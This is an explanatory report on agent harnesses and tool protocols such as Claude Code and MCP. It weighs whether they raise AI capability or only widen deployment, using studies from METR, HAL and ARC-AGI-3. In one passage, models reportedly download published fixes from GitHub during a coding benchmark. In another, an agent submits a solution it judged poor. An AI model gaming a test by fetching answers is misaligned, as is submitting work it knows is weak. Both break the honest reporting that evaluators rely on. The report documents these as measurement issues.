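# Agent harnesses and tool protocols: do they raise AI capability or speed its deployment?

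## Models, harnesses and tool protocols

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, which then stay fixed unless somebody trains the model again. A model can write a command to delete a file, but something else has to run the command.

An agent harness is the software that assembles the text that goes into the model, runs the actions specified in the model's output, feeds back the results and determines when to stop the loop. A model running in such a loop is an agent. A tool protocol is a common format through which a harness can use outside services, such as a database or a team chat, without a programmer having to write a new connection for every pairing of harness and service. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is a harness, and the Model Context Protocol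 (MCP), also from Anthropic, is a tool protocol.

Agent harnesses and tool protocols could speed up AI in two ways. They may let AI systems do things that no system could do before, or they may only bring abilities that models already have to more users and programs sooner. These effects are hard to tell apart, largely because it is hard to see where the model ends and the rest of the system begins, so this section starts by describing the parts.

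### What a tool call is

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." A programmer first gives the model a description of each available tool, including the form its inputs must take. To use a tool, the model outputs a short structured block, called a tool call, with the tool's name and inputs. Code outside the model picks out the block, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The whole conversation then goes back into the model, which produces its next output. The model receives the tool's description and result but not its code.

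This cycle repeats as long as the model's outputs contain tool calls. It normally ends when the model answers without one, though a length limit or a refusal can also end it. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the programmer sees only the result. Even then, the model only outputs the call, and other software executes it.

### A failing test and a note to the team

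In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file holds part of a program, and the tests are small programs that check whether that part works. The example takes four rounds. If the user also asked for a note in the team's channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the harness had an MCP connection to Slack, the note would add a fifth round.

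| Round | What the model does | What the harness does | What the tool connection does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first output | Nothing yet | Sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools | Supplies the Slack entries on that list |
| 1 | Outputs a call to run the tests | Runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures | Nothing |
| 2 | Outputs calls to read `auth.ts` and its test file | Returns the text of both files | Nothing |
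| 3 | Outputs an edit to `auth.ts` and a call to run the tests again | Changes the file, runs the tests and returns three passes | Nothing |
| 4 | Outputs a call to Slack's message tool, with a channel and the wording of the note | Checks that it has permission and passes the call on | Carries the call to Slack's server, which posts the note, and brings back the result |
| 5 | Writes a closing sentence with no tool call | Ends the loop and reports the cost | Nothing |

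The model does all of the diagnosis. Claude Code contains no rule for repairing this particular file, and in the first round the harness only ran a command and copied back the output a programmer would have seen on the screen.

A person could do the harness's part by hand. A programmer with only a chat window can run the tests, paste the error messages and the two files into the chat, copy the suggested fix into the editor and run the tests again. The model's contribution would be much the same. With the harness, nobody has to relay the results, and the model gets the result of its edit at once and can try again if the tests still fail. Over five rounds this is a convenience, but Anthropic describes harder jobs, such as reorganising a login module and updating its tests, as chains of dozens of tool calls, and few people would do all of those by hand.

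The harness also does work that a chat window does not. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that when a session approaches this limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. The summary keeps the user's requests and key code, but may lose detailed instructions from early in the session. Claude Code also loads a file of project notes at the start of each session and saves a copy of every file before the model edits it.

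The harness also controls permissions. Depending on the setting, Claude Code either asks the user before it changes files and runs commands, or has a second model screen most actions and block the risky ones. If the user refuses a call, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. Programmers who build on the same loop can cap its length or cost. A cap of two tool-using rounds would have stopped the run above after the model read both files but before the edit, leaving the bug in place. Harness choices can therefore decide whether a task succeeds even when the weights are identical, but how often they do has to be measured.

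The tool connection is used mainly in the fourth round. It leads to an MCP server, a small program that offers tools to AI applications. Slack runs this one itself, and announced it on 17 February 2026 in *Announcing the Slack MCP server and Real-time Search API* (Slack, 2026). The server's tools can search a workspace, read channels and send messages, among other things. Slack requires each user to authorise the application that connects, and lets workspace administrators approve and manage such applications.

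Programs could already post to Slack through its ordinary programming interface before the MCP server existed. A programmer could have written a custom tool to do this, and a model able to run commands could have called the interface directly, given a valid access key. The MCP server saves the custom work, though Slack applies the same rate limits whichever way a request arrives. Slack also claims that the server is "built specifically for LLM consumption", with descriptions and examples that help a language model find and use the right tool. If that is right, a model may use Slack better through the server as well as more easily.

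### Claude Code and MCP

MCP is the older of the two products. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024 because, according to its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), even the best models were cut off from the places where people keep their data, and every new data source needed its own connection. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic, which published it as an open standard. Any developer may write a server that offers data or tools, or an application that connects to such servers. At launch, Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, GitHub, Slack and several other systems, so a Slack connection of the kind in the fourth round existed about fifteen months before Slack announced its own.

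Anthropic's launch text for MCP made claims about both deployment and capability. Most of it was about extending models' reach by replacing many separate connectors with one standard. But Anthropic also wrote that MCP should help models give "better, more relevant responses", and that coding tools that adopted it would produce more functional code in fewer attempts.

Claude Code came three months later, on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced it as a limited research preview, alongside a new model. Claude Code runs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. It can search and edit code, run tests and submit changes to the code-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic reported that in early testing it finished in one pass some tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. The company also wrote at launch that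 it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding in order "to inform future model improvements".

In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, Bui (2026) names Aider and Open Interpreter among the earlier systems that showed coding agents could work in the terminal. Bui credits Claude Code with leading the wider move to the terminal and says every major AI lab now offers a terminal coding agent.

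The two products are separate but work together. Claude Code can fix the failing tests with its built-in tools, without an MCP server. An MCP server does nothing until an application connects to it, and that application need not come from Anthropic.

Definitions of "harness" vary. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it," and treats "scaffold" as a synonym. Bui uses "scaffolding" for whatever assembles the agent before the user's first request and "harness" for whatever runs afterwards. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* instead defines scaffolding as the instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness as the loop that calls the model. The broad sense, which covers all of these pieces, is convenient for the question of acceleration because they can all change while the model's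 weights stay the same.

The boundary between harness and model matters more, and it is blurred in two ways. First, an agent's test score measures the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explicitly says. Second, training can build a tool's format into the model's weights. Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, such as the one for running commands, and states that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

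### Why the question arose

People could ask about acceleration with any company's agent products, but they press Anthropic especially hard because of what it has said about itself. Its founders believed that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, and they were not confident that the change would go well. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) explains that someone with that worry would still build large models because some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods can work only on large models.

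The charge of inconsistency rests on a sentence in the same essay. Anthropic used "capabilities" to mean research that makes AI systems generally better at tasks, and wrote that it generally did not publish such work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress."

That is a reason for generally not publishing research, which is narrower than a promise not to advance capabilities. In the same passage, Anthropic acknowledged that it does capabilities research, which produces the models its safety researchers study. The company had also already changed its approach to releasing products. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and prioritized safety research over public release. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, citing a smaller gap between Claude and the best public systems.

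Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it must make every effort to avoid a situation in which research done for safety "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". Faster deployment was therefore a concern in its own right, at least for dangerous technologies. Showing that Claude Code and MCP only distribute existing ability would address the concern about capabilities but not the one about deployment.

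Some outsiders understood the policy as stronger than its text. A commenter on the forum thread *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying, roughly, that the company wanted to be near the front on capabilities but not at it, so as not to speed up a race. This secondhand paraphrase is good evidence only of what one reader had been led to expect. Andy Matuschak, in notes headed *Anthropic*, doubted that such restraint would last. Matuschak argued that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that the company had not discussed how its actions would affect other labs.

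In February 2025, Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the state of the art on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test made of real software faults, and launched Claude Code in the same post. This was a change from 2023, when Anthropic considered release acceptable because the gap to the public state of the art had become smaller. Anthropic did not revisit that position in the announcement.

Whether the earlier position covers a harness depends partly on what counts as an AI system. Anthropic's examples of capabilities research were making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Both improve the model itself, whereas using Claude Code or MCP doesn't change its weights. But Anthropic defined capabilities research as research aimed at making "AI systems generally better at any sort of task", and a model inside a harness is also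 an AI system.

On one reading, Claude Code and MCP breach the caution of 2023, because they let AI systems do things none could do before and show competitors how to do the same. On the other, they spread abilities the models already had, and so do not change the rate of capabilities progress.

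## How to tell a capability gain from a deployment gain

A new harness or protocol produces a capability gain if it improves the best result anyone can get from a model with the same weights and budget. It produces a deployment gain if it leads more people to use the model, or leads people to use it for more tasks or with more systems. A release can do both, but wider use alone is not a capability gain.

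To compare two harnesses fairly, testers should spend the same amount of money on each, because almost any agent does better with more attempts. A harness that runs a model a hundred times and keeps the best answer will usually beat one that runs it once.

The test uses the best result rather than the typical one, for a reason that also applies in safety testing. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, advises evaluators to aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after plausible further work, such as fine-tuning or better prompts. METR (2024) points out that someone who wants to misuse a model may do that work, so a score for the model as it stands can understate the risk. In a related report, METR (2024) also recommends a safety margin, partly because outsiders might steal the weights and improve the system.

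METR has also compared Claude Code with good alternatives. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, and tested both models in METR's own default harnesses. It measured each model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Neither product seemed to do better than the default harnesses, so Claude Code gave METR no capability gain on those tasks. A programmer who had only a chat window would have gained a great deal from Claude Code, but most of that would be a deployment gain.

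Slack's MCP server looks like a deployment gain too, since it mainly saves programmers the work of building a custom connection. Only a comparison at equal cost would show whether its tool descriptions also add some capability.

A harness may add capability even though it does not change the model's weights, but sometimes it only lets the model use an ability it already had. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an awkward harness can keep a model from showing what it can do, while a harness with a lot of built-in support for a task may do part of the work itself.

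There is also theoretical evidence that some harnesses let a model do things that a model of the same size cannot learn to do alone. In experiments reported in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained "student" models, working without a harness, to match a "teacher" that used one. Students the same size as their teachers performed worse, but the gap narrowed or closed when the students were larger, wrote out longer reasoning or had a simpler harness to match. The paper's proof assumes a conjecture from complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰), which implies that some search problems, such as finding a route through a network, need more sequential steps than a fixed number of parallel layers can supply. If the conjecture holds, a harness that calls a model repeatedly can carry out searches that a model limited to a short chain of reasoning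 cannot.

Under this test, a harness advances the capability frontier if it achieves a result that nobody could get before at that price, whether it uncovers a hidden ability or supplies a missing one.

### A harness that reaches the same score for less

Suppose an old harness scores 60% on a benchmark for $100, and a new one scores 60% for $20. The old harness scores only 40% for $20, so the new one raises the best score at that budget by 20 points. Someone with $100 could already get 60%, and gains only if they can spend the savings on a better result, for instance by running five attempts and reliably picking out the right answer.

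Researchers have described the same pattern in the cost of training models. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) introduced two terms for it, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied them to compute, the computing power used in training. When training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and a given sum buys better performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Almost anyone could then afford the old result, and the biggest spenders could buy more with the same money.

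The reasoning about cheaper training also applies to a harness that makes a model cheaper to run. Such a harness usually brings both a deployment gain and a capability gain, and the balance depends on how much performance on the task can still improve. Pilz and colleagues note that once performance can hardly improve, greater efficiency mostly helps those who are behind.

### A harness that brings ordinary users up to expert level

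If experts could already get a result from a model at the same running cost, a harness that lets everyone else get it produces a deployment gain, however large the change feels to users.

The gap between expert users and everyone else seems wide. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), written to persuade governments to use AI more, compares subscribers on the same ChatGPT plan. A user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of what OpenAI calls "thinking capabilities" as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much. This is measured by how much text a model generates while it reasons. Even among active users of the company's business plan, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

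These figures measure use and don't show how much better the heavy users' results are. A person with easy questions also needs little reasoning. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, and it sells the tools it wants people to use more. Still, the figures make it plausible that a ready-made harness could change what millions of people get from a model while frontier capability stays the same.

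This case also shows that the distinction between capability and deployment gains holds only if the budget covers the resources used to run the system and excludes those used to build it. An expert may spend weeks building a harness. If the budget included that labour, a free ready-made harness would raise the best result available to anyone short of time or money, and nearly every deployment gain would count as a capability gain.

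### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points gained with a harness may be worth more on a hard mathematics test than on a quiz, so the number of points alone doesn't show how large the improvement is. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

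Suppose a model scores 50% on a test and 60% with a new harness. Now imagine a series of bigger models without the harness, each making the best use of its training compute. If the first one to reach 60% took five times the original model's training compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. In general, the gain is C′/C, where C is the original model's training compute and C′ is that of the plain model that matches the improved score.

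Davidson and colleagues used published results, not their own experiments, to survey five kinds of technique that improve a model after its main training. They mostly looked for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it, which is why many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train.

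| Kind of technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions and revises failed attempts | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
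| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |

Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the survey, put the typical gain at 5 to 30 times. The one-time compute required was always under 10% of the original training compute and often under 0.1%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) brought the result to policymakers as a gain of roughly five times for less than 1% of the compute, and warned that policy may have to anticipate such improvements.

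The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It dates from the time of GPT-4, and most people no longer use its baseline, a model with none of these techniques. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues described one of the techniques they counted, training models to follow instructions, as standard practice. Also, not all five kinds of technique are harness changes. Toolformer and the data techniques alter the weights, so they fall outside a test that keeps the weights fixed.

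The LATS entry keeps the weights fixed but shows another difficulty. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with simple prompting, even though GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train. But LATS called the model about 80 times per problem. The compute-equivalent gain reflects the difference in training compute, while the extra calls are recorded in a separate column. A technique can therefore have a high compute-equivalent gain without improving the best result at a fixed running budget.

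Davidson and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. A gain measured on a small model may grow or shrink on a larger one. A very high figure may only mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. For one combination of techniques, they extrapolated from a few data points and got a figure of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, which they did not believe. Researchers may also choose benchmarks that make their methods look better.

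The measure's most serious limit for judging Claude Code is that it can't be applied to tasks no plain model could do. A model without a harness cannot run code or browse the web, however much compute goes into its training, so C′ does not exist for those tasks. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead, but there was little data for that in 2023.

### Splitting a score between model and harness

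In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write an agent's score as B(M, H), where M is the model and H the harness. In this notation, a new harness gives a model a capability gain if it raises the highest B(M, H) that the model can reach with any available harness within the budget.

Zhang and colleagues ask a different question, namely how much of the variation in scores comes from each part. If several models each run in several harnesses, every score breaks down into four terms:

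B(M, H) = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is a model's average score across all the harnesses minus the overall average, and the harness effect is a harness's average score across all the models minus the overall average. The interaction is what is left of a score after subtracting the overall average and both effects. It is large when a harness suits one model much better than another. The variance of the scores, a standard measure of their spread, divides exactly into a part for the models, a part for the harnesses and a part for the interaction.

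Zhang and colleagues ran three models of similar strength in three harnesses, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness did not retry failed tool calls or compress the history. The improved harness did both, and the full harness also added self-checks and a way to return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
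| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by at most 5 points. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models. The ranking of the models also changed between harnesses. Zhang and colleagues compared the order of each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the order flipped in six of nine cases.

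The figure of 7.8 needs some care because both averages include the interaction between harness and model. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove this in *MedicalHarness* and recommend reporting the interaction separately. When it is separated in the scores above, the harness accounts for about seven eighths of the variance, the interaction for a tenth and the model for 3%.

Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal coding scores and three harnesses that differed a great deal, so a large harness share was likely from the start and does not show that harnesses matter more than models in general. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable strength, and they do not present 7.8 as a universal ratio.

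*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a wider range of models. It tested eight models, from the small GPT-5-nano to leading systems such as Claude Opus 4.6, on 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in a common harness and in its own developer's harness. The spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

Wang and colleagues' medical study shows that the choice of models to compare can change the result even within one experiment. They ran five models in five harnesses, including Claude Code, on 107 tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%. On questions about long patient histories, changing the model mattered more than changing the harness when they counted all five models, but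 the harness mattered more when they counted only the three models in their main results.

These shares measure the spread within a particular sample, so we can't use them to tell whether a harness raises capability. Adding a broken harness to the sample would increase the harness share without enabling anyone to do anything new. The better evidence of a capability gain in Zhang and colleagues' table is that all three models got their best score in the full harness, though it also cost somewhat more to run than the improved one.

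### Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard

A comparison from late 2025 shows how a large interaction between model and harness affects which one gets credit for a gain. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton, ran many models in one standard harness, CORE-Agent, to compare them fairly.

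Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 42% in that harness, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 51%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tried Opus 4.5 in a harness built on Claude Code, and it scored 78%. HAL reported the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, along with figures for two of Anthropic's Sonnet models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change of harness |
|---|---|---|---|
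| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |

When a team changes both its model and its harness, the order of the changes can determine how much of the gain is credited to each. A team that moves from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would raise its score by 27 points, from 51% to 78%. If it upgrades the model first, the score falls to 42% and then rises to 78% with the new harness, so the model is credited with −9 points and the harness with +36. If it changes the harness first, the score also falls to 42%, so the harness is credited with −9 points and the model with +36.

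Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made credits the model and the harness with 13.5 points each, but it hides how much the gain depended on combining them. Each change alone lowered the score by 9 points. If these effects had simply added up, making both changes would have lowered the score to 33%. The actual score was 45 points higher because of the interaction between them. This interaction accounts for 58% of the variance among the four Opus scores, and the model and the harness account for 21% each.

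The results for the Sonnet models are much simpler. Going from Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent to Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code adds 29 points. The harness accounts for 18 of them if it changes last and 14 if it changes first, or 16 on average, which leaves 13 for the model. The interaction is only 4 points, so here it is reasonable to say that the model and the harness each contributed about half.

The smaller differences may be noise. Scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard move in steps of 2.2 points, which implies 45 tasks, and each of these eight scores comes from a single run. A drop of 9 points is four tasks, and switching Opus 4.1 to a higher reasoning setting lowered its score by the same amount. The rise of 36 points is 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Even if both drops were noise and the true changes were zero, the whole gain would still be attributed to whichever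 change came second.

HAL later raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78% to 95% after checking the answers by hand, without a change to the model or harness. The team accepted eight answers that the automatic grading had scored too strictly and removed a task that had become impossible because its data was no longer online. HAL lists a hand-checked score only for this run, so putting 95% in the table beside seven uncorrected scores would inflate the interaction from 45 points to 62.

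It may therefore be impossible to divide the credit for a gain between the model and the harness. The test for a capability gain avoids this problem by holding the model fixed while comparing harnesses. With Opus 4.1, Claude Code brought no gain on this benchmark. With Opus 4.5, it scored 36 points higher than CORE-Agent, cost little more than half as much to run, and raised the best score on HAL's leaderboard from 51% to 78%.

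How much of that gain is specific to Claude Code depends on how well other harnesses would have done. The HAL team was unsure why the score jumped. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. If the instructions were the problem, any good harness might have done nearly as well. METR tested the same model on different tasks and found no advantage for Claude Code, which makes this a serious possibility.

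## What a harness adds when the model stays the same

A harness can raise a fixed model's score by preventing failures that have little to do with the model's ability, such as running out of context or never receiving the right document. Published estimates range from no measurable effect to a gain of 80 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from researchers using different baselines.

### What each part of a harness prevents

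Even a very capable model will fail if the text its harness sends it leaves out something the task depends on. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA, a test whose questions need facts from more than one article. The paper's simple harness ran two searches, but the second only repeated the question. In 128 attempts, the model never received the article on the producer George Litto, and it answered that its texts did not name the producer of the film *Blow Out*. A better harness used the second search to look up what the first had found. The model then received the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

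When a long task fills the context window, a harness must either stop or remove some text. Claude Code can continue by summarising, which is known as compaction. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a more mechanical method that shortens old tool results as the window fills and intervenes when the agent repeats itself or stalls. With a window of 20,480 tokens (words or parts of words), an unchanged model fully solved 72 of 169 coding tasks using this method, compared with 43 without it. The same settings also helped three other models.

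That window is very small by current standards, and memory management matters less when the window is larger. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with no memory management, on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one Qwen model, 11 of the 45 attempts ended because the window overflowed. But two harnesses that compacted the conversation also failed most of those 11 tasks, so compaction would have prevented few of the failures.

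Ready-made tools help some models more than others. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied tools, planning and memory across four models in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. The tools helped models that were poor at writing terminal commands, but models that wrote them well succeeded more often, and at lower cost, with the terminal alone. Tools can also inflate a score by letting a model look up the answer. When Liu and Han left web access on, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and turned off web access.

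A plan or to-do list helps keep an agent from giving up early or losing track of what remains. Fan and colleagues found that planning made weaker models more successful, at extra cost, because those models tended to abandon tasks too soon. For stronger models, planning mostly cut repeated checking, which saved money but slightly lowered success. METR saw a plan do harm in one case, when Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, followed a four-step plan to the end, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Some harnesses also use subagents, separate runs of a model that each take on part of the job, so that the details do not fill the main conversation.

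Verification steps in a harness do not always stop an agent from submitting a wrong answer that looks right. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses, of which only OpenHands-SDK had explicit verification steps. It was also the only one whose failures included plausible but wrong solutions that the agent had accepted as finished, with 14 in 100 attempts. However, OpenHands-SDK solved 69% of tasks that required writing a program from scratch, compared with 38% for each of the others, though there were only eight such tasks.

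The harness also controls when an attempt ends. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code and a harness called OpenCode both limited the length of a single model response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt. With one Qwen model, 34 OpenCode attempts on a larger set of 445 tasks ended this way, and all but one failed. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with that model, and this rule probably explains much of the gap. With a higher limit, OpenCode completed some of the tasks it had failed, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

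The parts also affect one another, as Rombaut (2026) argues in *Inside the Scaffold*, a comparison of coding agents' source code. The gains from separate parts therefore may not add up, so whole harnesses have to be tested as well.

### Large effects on ARC-AGI-3

The largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation publishes 25 of the games and keeps 55 in a "semi-private" set for testing models.

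Scores measure how few actions a player needs rather than how many games it finishes. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the credit for a completed level as roughly (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit. The fifth level of a game also counts five times as much as the first. A harness that loses what the model learned early on is therefore especially damaging to the score, because most of the points come from later levels.

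OpenAI found such a problem in July 2026. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with compaction instead of the cut-off, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

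In September, the foundation made a similar comparison on the semi-private set with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but the two runs used different amounts of reasoning. The full results allow a comparison at each reasoning setting.

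| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 | 61.5 |

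The model scored higher and cost less with the Provider Adapter at every setting. In the Standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

The difference between the two baselines, 13.3% in July and 62.7% in September, is not a reliable measure of progress between models, because the games were different. The harness may also have changed. The two harnesses look alike, since both dropped private reasoning and kept visible notes, but ARC Prize's September account does not mention the 175,000-character limit. The closest match to Astra's 62.7% is GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%, because ARC Prize's official leaderboard leaves out results on the public games.

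There is also no simple way to convert scores on one set into scores on the other. The technical report describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. None of this affects the gain within each experiment, where the model and the games stayed the same.

Most of the jump from 13.3% to 38.3% corrected a measurement that had been too low and did not advance the frontier. OpenAI was already using retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, before it ran the July experiment, so a programmer who used the same settings could already have had the higher score. The capability gain came earlier, when developers first built these features into systems people could use.

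ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

The gap is smaller for at least one later model. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79.3% in the Standard harness and 97.7% in the Provider Adapter, both at high reasoning. That gap is 18 points, compared with 45 for Astra at the same setting. By late November, the best score in ARC Prize's *Results* was GPT-6.2's 100%, so researchers can no longer use the games to test whether a better harness would help the strongest models.

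### A hundredfold difference in cost

In August 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied the effects of harnesses using results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Princeton project behind the CORE-Bench comparison. The benchmarks included coding, web browsing and scientific work. In some cases, a harness built for the benchmark matched a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so the largest saving from switching harnesses was equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

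The paper also estimated whether models or harnesses explained more of the differences in accuracy. Price and benchmark together accounted for about 52% of the variance. Adding the harness's identity to the calculation improved the fit more than adding the model's identity did.

Both results depend heavily on the baseline, the leaderboard's own general-purpose harness, which requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search. Gundlach and colleagues stress that another baseline would have given different figures, and that the specialised harnesses may be so closely fitted to their benchmarks that they would do worse elsewhere. Most of these harnesses ran on only one benchmark. The hundredfold saving is therefore a best case against one harness, and does not show how much any specialised harness improved on the next-best alternative.

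The effects also differed between benchmarks. On a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific papers, a harness that let models debug their own programs made them more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, switching from the general harness to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others.

### Small effects between competent harnesses

METR had reason to expect small gains from a better harness long before it tested Claude Code. In 2024, it measured how agents built on GPT-4 improved on 195 tasks. The original model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded on 5% of the tasks in a basic harness. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%. METR then added tools to the harness, along with a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.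 METR wrote that it still expected substantial room for improvement, but the experiment gave little evidence that a better harness was an easy way to achieve it.

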